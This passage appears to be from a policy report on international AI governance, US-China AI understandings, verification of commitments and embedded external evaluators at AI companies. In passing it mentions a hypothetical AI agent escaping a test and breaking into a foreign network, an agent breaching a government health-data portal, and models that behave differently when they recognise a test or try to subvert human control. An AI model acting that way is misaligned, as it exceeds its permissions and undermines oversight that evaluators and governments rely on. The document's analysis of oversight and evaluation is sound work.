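Britain said that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. A year later in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States then signed the declaration, which suggests that the text required little. A signature on such a declaration is weak evidence of a state's intentions, so a refusal can be more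 informative. By refusing to sign in Paris, the United States accepted some diplomatic embarrassment to show that it disliked the direction of the talks.

The summits did more for coordination. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which gave them a common account of the evidence. In November 2024, several governments also launched a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the network's purpose as sharing research and developing common approaches to testing. They regret that it left out China. Members have little reason to cheat, since an institute that used incompatible tests would lose the benefit of the other members' results.

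In September 2026, about twenty countries and the European Union called for international coordination on AI, and the United States refused to take part. According to VOA, President Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The other governments can still agree on common tests or reporting forms without the United States, although these will be less useful if American developers don't use them. US absence would weaken a limit on dangerous development much more, because the limit would hold back the countries that accepted it while the leading country continued.

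### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing for risks before release and publishing what a model can and cannot do. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report on their progress through a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

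Participants describe how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, handle incidents, label AI-generated content, and divide responsibility for all this within the company. They also report on their safety research and work meant to benefit society. The OECD published the first answers in April 2025, from about twenty organisations including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The OECD does not audit the answers. A reader can learn that a company says it tests for dangerous abilities, but not whether the tests were any good or whether managers acted on the results. The framework therefore includes reporting, as the Paris cycle does, but not expert review. It is useful mainly because companies answer the same questions, so customers, journalists and regulators can compare the answers and notice what a company leaves out. A developer can avoid the comparison by declining to take part.

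### American and Chinese understandings

The United States and China have the most capable AI industries, so an informal understanding between them could matter more than a declaration with ninety signatures. But they often disagree about what they have agreed to. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) notes that several of their informal deals failed in 2025 for this reason. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced an agreement on "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their official accounts and concludes that the two governments meant different things by the term.

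The two governments have reached three main understandings on AI.

| Understanding | Is there a text? | Do both sides describe it alike? | What would be a breach? | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes, in each government's summary of the meeting | Yes | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | Almost no one outside the government concerned |
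| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in each government's list of outcomes | Mostly | Refusing to hold talks or set up the channel; for incidents, undefined | Both sides for the talks; sometimes only the country responsible for an incident |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | No | No | Unclear | Almost no one outside the military concerned |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

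At a meeting in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its own account of the meeting, but the two presidents signed no joint document.

An automatic launch system would clearly breach the statement, but it is less clear how the statement applies to an AI system that only advises. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a machine's warning of incoming missiles, with no time to check it. A human would still formally make the decision, but the machine would have largely determined it. Outsiders could hardly detect either arrangement, because nuclear launch procedures are among governments' most closely guarded secrets.

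The promise is still fairly credible, because neither leader has an obvious reason to give a machine this power. The United States had already made human involvement its policy in a 2022 review of its nuclear forces. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce the policy.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

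An earlier attempt at regular talks went badly. To a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

The US and Chinese governments tried again in 2026. During the Beijing summit in May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides could talk because America was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

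The published Chinese and US versions are nearly identical. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which lists AI seventh of eight items and puts the next exchange "in" November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), puts it "by" November.

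The American and Chinese accounts differ more noticeably over a name. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The name itself matters little, but the difference shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other does not confirm.

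Holding the talks is mostly a matter of coordination. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. Either side can use a better test without losing anything if the other uses it too. Such exchanges have limits, because a method for finding dangerous abilities may also reveal how advanced a country's models are. Trump told reporters after the September summit that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as CBS News reported, and that America would not be "putting on brakes".

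The incident channel involves both coordination and restraint. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese network. If Washington warns Beijing, the embarrassment does it 20 units of harm. If it keeps quiet and Beijing discovers the intrusion, Beijing may mistake it for an attack, and the expected harm to Washington is 100 units. Keeping quiet therefore does Washington less expected harm whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. Governments would have good reason to report incidents that the other side would probably notice anyway, but much less reason to report hidden ones.

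Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which incidents should call for a warning. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data. If a similar breach happened in China without disrupting services, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's test but perhaps not under Chan's.

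By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Governments might stop using even a well-designed channel in a crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Refusing to answer is an easy way to show anger, and governments are most tempted to do it when relations are worst. Triolo thought the AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protected the sensitive information that passed through it. A narrow technical line run by engineers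 might also be a less attractive target for political protest than a line between defence chiefs.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) adds that the White House did not respond to a request for comment, though Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference.

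The Chinese account was more general. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those remarks are compatible with what Bessent described, but they don't mention military decisions or confirm that the presidents agreed on a rule.

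The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing at least two different rules. The first rule it quotes is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general orders an attack and sends a hundred drones that choose their own targets. This would break the first rule, because the drones make military decisions alone, but satisfy the second, because a human launched the operation. Neither version defines a "major" operation or specifies whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is "involved".

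Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. The United States has similar ambitions. In September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

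A breach of an agreement to keep humans involved in drone strikes would be very hard to prove. A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target, and a government accused of cheating could say that an officer had approved the strike. Even complete military records would not show whether a breach had occurred until the two countries had agreed on what human involvement means.

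The understanding is therefore a weak commitment. Until China confirms it, the United States can't count on China to agree that a promise exists. The understanding may still have some value. If both presidents repeated it publicly in the same words, it could become a focal point for more detailed talks, and officers in each military could cite it when they argued for human checks.

### Can self-interest replace enforcement?

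MacCarthy and Schonander think it is a mistake to treat such talks as arms control. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, calls "parallel" action. Each country would adopt a safeguard because it sees the benefit for itself, tell the other what it is doing, and ask for nothing in return. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a possible model.

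This kind of parallel restraint needs no enforcement, since G is negative for each country on its own. It also avoids disputes over who conceded more, and an accusation of cheating need not end it, because neither side complied for the other's sake. China's position on military AI fits this description. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that in March 2026, months before the Shenzhen meeting, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that all weapon systems must remain under human control. He said this while criticising the American military, so it was hardly a concession to the United States.

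Restraint based on a country's self-interest lasts only as long as that interest does. Suppose that requiring a human to approve strikes harms a country by 10 points through lost speed but benefits it by 30 points by preventing mistakes. The country is 20 points better off with the requirement and will keep it without any agreement. If its rival then deploys automated weapons that respond in seconds, the harm from lost speed might rise to 50 points. The country would then be 20 points better off removing the human, and a promise with no penalty for breaking it would not prevent that.

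Political interests can also shift. Bessent said America was willing to talk because it was in the lead, and it could lose that lead. Trump had about two years left in office when he told Xi at the Shenzhen meeting that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The example also shows that the two countries' choices depend on each other more than the word "parallel" suggests. Each prefers to keep human approval if the other does, and to remove it if the other has, but neither can see the other's choice. If a country thinks there is a chance q that its rival has removed human approval, its expected gain from doing the same is 20q − 20(1 − q), which is positive once q exceeds 0.5. Both countries could therefore remove human approval out of suspicion, even though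 both would rather have kept it. A statement alone might lower q a little, and evidence that approval is still required would lower it further. This is why some researchers want the two governments to develop ways of checking each other's military AI even where neither currently wants to cheat.

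## Checking whether a commitment is kept

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitment. In the condition G ≤ p × L, verification raises p, the chance that others catch a breach. It also helps parties that want to comply, because evidence that the other side is keeping its commitment gives them less reason to break their own out of suspicion.

### From a vague promise to a checkable claim

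Nobody can verify a promise to "develop AI responsibly", because people will disagree about what would count as breaking it. To make a promise checkable, the parties have to name an activity, a threshold, the evidence that would show whether someone had crossed it, and the people who will see that evidence. Two vague promises might become checkable like this:

| | Promise between states | Promise by a developer |
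|---|---|---|
| Vague version | "We will not build dangerous AI" | "We will test our models thoroughly" |
| Activity | Training a new model | Letting staff use a new model inside the company |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁴ operations | Any use before the model has passed an agreed set of tests |
| Evidence | Chip counts, power use and training records from large data centres | Dated test results, and logs of when staff first used the model |
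| Who sees it | Inspectors from both countries | An outside evaluator with access to internal records |

Checking whether a commitment is kept usually means replacing what people care about with something they can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so the report focuses on limits on training computation, although a country can respect such a limit and still build a dangerous system.

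The threshold also determines how much work inspectors have. They must account for all computing power above the level at which a violation becomes possible, and the agreement must specify which types of chip count (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A threshold of 100,000 advanced chips would leave them a few enormous sites to watch, while the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover many university laboratories.

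Some claims relate more directly to safety. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests checking that the model running on a given set of chips is the one that passed agreed tests, or that training is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has a commercial interest here. It points out that some tools can check several different rules while others work for only one claim, so engineers need governments and companies to choose their priorities before the tools are built.

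### Why an alarm is not proof

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, of which 100 are breaking the rules. Their equipment raises an alarm at 90 percent of the violators, but also at 5 percent of the compliant sites.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Complying | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 90 are correct, so an alarm is right about two-thirds of the time. That share also depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 sites were violators, the same equipment would give 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and an alarm would be right only 15 percent of the time. The absence of an alarm is more informative here than an alarm. With 100 violators, a site that raises no alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being one of them, down from 10 percent before the check.

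An alarm therefore justifies inspecting a site but is weak grounds for punishing it. If a second check is just as accurate and fails for different reasons, a site that sets off both has a 97 percent chance of being a violator. The second check adds nothing if it repeats the first one's mistake. For example, if an unusual cooling system makes a data centre's power use look suspicious, reading the same meter again will produce the same false alarm.

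Waiting for a second check before punishing a site weakens deterrence only slightly. If every alarm brought the penalty L, the expected penalty would be 0.9 × L for a violator and 0.05 × L for a complying site, so complying would reduce a site's expected penalty by 0.85 × L. If the penalty required two independent alarms, the expected penalties would be 0.81 × L and 0.0025 × L, a reduction of about 0.81 × L. Inspectors would wrongly punish about 2 complying sites instead of 45.

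The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated checks. A government that complies perfectly but is checked every month, with a 5 percent error rate, has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Unless the agreement sets out in advance how to respond to an alarm, the accuser will look hostile for asking about it and the accused government will look evasive when it objects.

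The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests led to a dispute of this kind. During the 1980s the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists replied that the American method overestimated Soviet explosions, because shock waves lost less energy in the rock under the Soviet test site than under Nevada. More readings from the same distant instruments could not settle the dispute. In 1988 the two countries let each other's scientists measure an explosion at close range, and the improved methods that followed made it possible to ratify the treaty that set the limit.

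### How states could check one another

Some methods need no permission from the country under suspicion. Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and human sources to learn what a government or company is doing. But they are often unwilling to reveal how they know something, so their evidence is more useful for prompting an inspection than for winning a public dispute.

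Whistleblowers can explain what a data center is used for. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief for the United Nations, lists legal protection for them among its main verification mechanisms, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers say. This works better in some countries than others, and a government can't count on hearing from engineers in a rival country.

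Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number those companies sell with the number that data-centre operators declare. Any difference would need explaining, though broken or resold chips could account for some of it. The records are not yet good enough for this comparison. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, the US agency that enforces export controls has a small budget and outdated technology. Even the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the agency would not fully solve these problems, so IAPS favours methods that private companies can help carry out.

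Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure how much power the site uses. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full power draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is as much as several thousand homes. Measurements of power, heat and network traffic can show that chips are busy and how closely they are working together, but reveal less about what the chips are computing.

On-site inspectors can learn more. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have them continuously verify how chips are used at every declared cluster. If inspectors could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let them confirm that the chips stayed off. This idea comes from American meat inspection, in which a plant may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

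To check a training run after it has finished, inspectors need records that nobody has altered. A developer can show that its records are unaltered by using a "hash", a short code that is calculated from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. During training, the developer gives inspectors the hash of each day's records but keeps the records private. If inspectors later ask for a day's records, they recalculate the hash and compare it with the one they already hold.

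This proves that the records are unchanged, but not that they were true to begin with, so inspectors would also rerun a sample of the computation. Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 segments, and 50 of them do not match what happened. By rerunning 60 segments at random, or 6 percent of the computation, inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch.

Hardware could produce some of this evidence automatically. A chip, or a separate device attached to it, could issue a signed statement of what it had run, much as a tachograph records how long a lorry driver has been on the road. Both countries would have to trust the device and whoever designed and manufactured it. The draft treaty would also let its council disable chips remotely if it could not confirm compliance. Governments would probably find that much harder to accept than a recording device.

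### How much of this is ready

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that brings together AI experts from different countries, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, hashes and repeated computations under proof, and the monitoring of chips, power and networks under infrastructure.

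The United States and China have worked together on sensitive technology before. In 2018, specialists from both countries helped convert a Chinese-built research reactor in Nigeria so that it no longer needed weapons-grade uranium. That was easier than cooperation on AI would be, because neither country had to open its own most valuable facilities to the other.

Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it gives negotiators a shared vocabulary that researchers from both countries helped develop.

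*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a technical review from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that verifying others would need major investment. According to the review, verification for AI in data centres is achievable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes one scheme in which engineers would install simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in two countries' data centres. The devices would send encrypted records to a separate data centre that both countries had inspected and trusted. This centre would check the records and report only whether they showed compliance, so neither country would see the other's code or models.

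The review is much less optimistic about mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where it expects severe political obstacles. By this estimate, a cap on large training runs would be easier to verify than the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Technical estimates also leave out some obstacles. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, explicitly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, any of which could block a device that works.

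### Inspection without giving away secrets

Evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it. A full copy of a model and its training code would show the rival much of what a developer had built, but it would also let the rival use the model. Suppose an agreement is worth 40 to a state, and the secrets inspectors would learn are worth 50. The state will refuse the inspection even if it intends to comply, so its refusal doesn't prove that it is cheating. If a method that revealed less reduced the loss to 15, the state would accept.

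American and Russian inspectors dealt with this problem under New START, a nuclear arms treaty in force from 2011 to February 2026. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so inspectors could count them without learning about their design. If the hosts said an object under a cover was not nuclear, inspectors could use a radiation detector to check.

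Inspectors could check compliance this way because the treaty limited the number of warheads, not how well they were designed. A cap on training operations has the same advantage, since inspectors can add up the computation without seeing the finished model. Checking a rule about what a model can do, or what its developer trained it for, requires much more intrusive inspection.

New START also shows that inspection depends on continued consent. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

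*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews the record of three types of nuclear agreement and is cautiously optimistic about verifying agreements on AI. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments could close the gaps quickly once they had the political will.

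Some Chinese experts want something similar. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, urges scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing models or trade secrets. Dong adds that verification can't remove politics from AI, since countries will still disagree about where to set limits.

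### How outsiders check a developer

Governments can verify each other's promises about AI only if someone knows what the companies are doing. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is well equipped to find out. In the Spanish-language commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin report that the main US federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

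China has more legal power over its companies but spreads it across many agencies. In *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express), the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

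American developers therefore largely decide for themselves how much outsiders can check. In self-reporting, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports on its own models, the company selects the evidence and draws the conclusions. Self-reporting is inexpensive and can be informative, but the UN brief warns that it does not replace outside checks.

A commissioned review adds an outside opinion. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For its updated review, METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer invited by a company can still disagree with it, but depends heavily on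 the documents and answers the company provides.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also test models too late. Until recently they often tested only the final version, shortly before release, but a model can cause harm earlier, when staff begin using it inside the company, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which tests of the model can't reveal, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It sells this kind of expertise, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about timing.

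Access is of limited use without enough time and staff. After that incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI over three visits totalling six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

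### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 both companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave METR this access the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence privately and publish reasoned conclusions.

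Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share it when an assessment depends on it. METR keeps the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

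Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may object publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, has narrower access than METR and needs the company's approval to publish.

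OpenAI announced its own agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task. All four can publish, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Scope | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
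| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions; rules on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | One training run at first | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
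| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Described only as "deep access" | Redactions and delays; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The details matter most when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team had skipped a safety test and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, but it would need other evidence to report the skipped test.

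OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI may not withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but hard for an outsider to enforce, since a document can be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* leave a different gap, because the nonprofit research laboratory can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. The public will therefore learn nothing directly about the kind of model that worries Apollo most. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

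Delaying publication of a finding can be reasonable, since publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers. In September OpenAI included time to fix problems before publication among its seven principles for outside assessment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But fixing a flaw does not always change what the public should have known before using the model. If the delay lasts past the model's release, people can start using it before they learn of the finding.

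No American regulation requires a developer to host embedded evaluators, so these arrangements last only as long as the companies want them. Apollo's pilot runs for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, starting in early December, and extending either would require OpenAI's agreement. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is also voluntary.

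OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which asks only for independent assessment, but doesn't meet Altman's more demanding pledge.

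### Who chooses the evaluator

Both companies choose who examines them. OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends and decides which employees Apollo may interview. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if no one asks it to change a finding.

Letting a company choose its evaluator can distort the results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a serious problem. If the company picks one at random, it gets a clean report 20 percent of the time. If it can predict from their methods and past work which evaluators would miss the problem, it can get a clean report 67 percent of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the five would miss it.

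Financial ties add to the difficulty. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's task resembles contract work. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

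The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some factories randomly chosen auditors, paid those auditors from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

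AI developers could copy most of this. They could pay for evaluations through a common fund, and a regulator or independent body could assign evaluators for fixed terms that developers couldn't cut short. A second team could repeat a sample of each evaluator's work. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills, and judging whether a model might deceive its developer is much more difficult than measuring smoke from a chimney.

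Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave. Examiners also work for an agency that can impose penalties, while METR can only publish its findings.

Even without a regulator, evaluators can limit the damage by reporting how they worked. Transluce will disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". A company can still refuse access for a good reason, but readers will know that it did, and can give less weight to a favourable report that rests on very little evidence.

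## Pledges that AI companies make to governments

AI companies have made three main sets of safety pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Breaking a pledge is not in itself illegal, and all three sets left the companies to judge whether they had done enough.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

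- try to make their models misbehave before release, and have outsiders try too, which the industry calls "red-teaming"
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect their "model weights", the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief would need to copy it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
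- publish what their models can and cannot do, and how they tested them
- do research on risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scope changed between the first two signings. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have released a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The promises could then apply to companies behind the leaders, but they still didn't cover a new model slightly weaker than a company's best.

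Some of the promises were too vague for anyone to check. For example, companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children" without saying what either would involve. Nobody was responsible for monitoring whether they kept these promises.

### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the pledge to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. The pledge's vague wording was a main cause of disagreement, so even people who had studied the promises closely could not always tell whether a company had kept them.

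The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 percent, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven did not publish enough evidence to satisfy any of the three indicators, and the best, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, satisfied two. A company with a low score may still have protected its weights, because publishing security measures in detail could help a thief. Some of the companies also hardly develop models of their own. The highest average, 92 percent, was for identifying AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and mostly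 passed for that reason. The eight that did averaged 84 percent.

Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Far fewer could show that they had done things with less commercial value. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every type of risk that the pledge names. The condition G ≤ p × L would predict this for a promise with little monitoring and no penalty, since companies then keep the parts that they have their own reasons to keep.

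The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company can protect its weights and say nothing about it, or publish a policy that its managers ignore. The researchers also gave credit for a useful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

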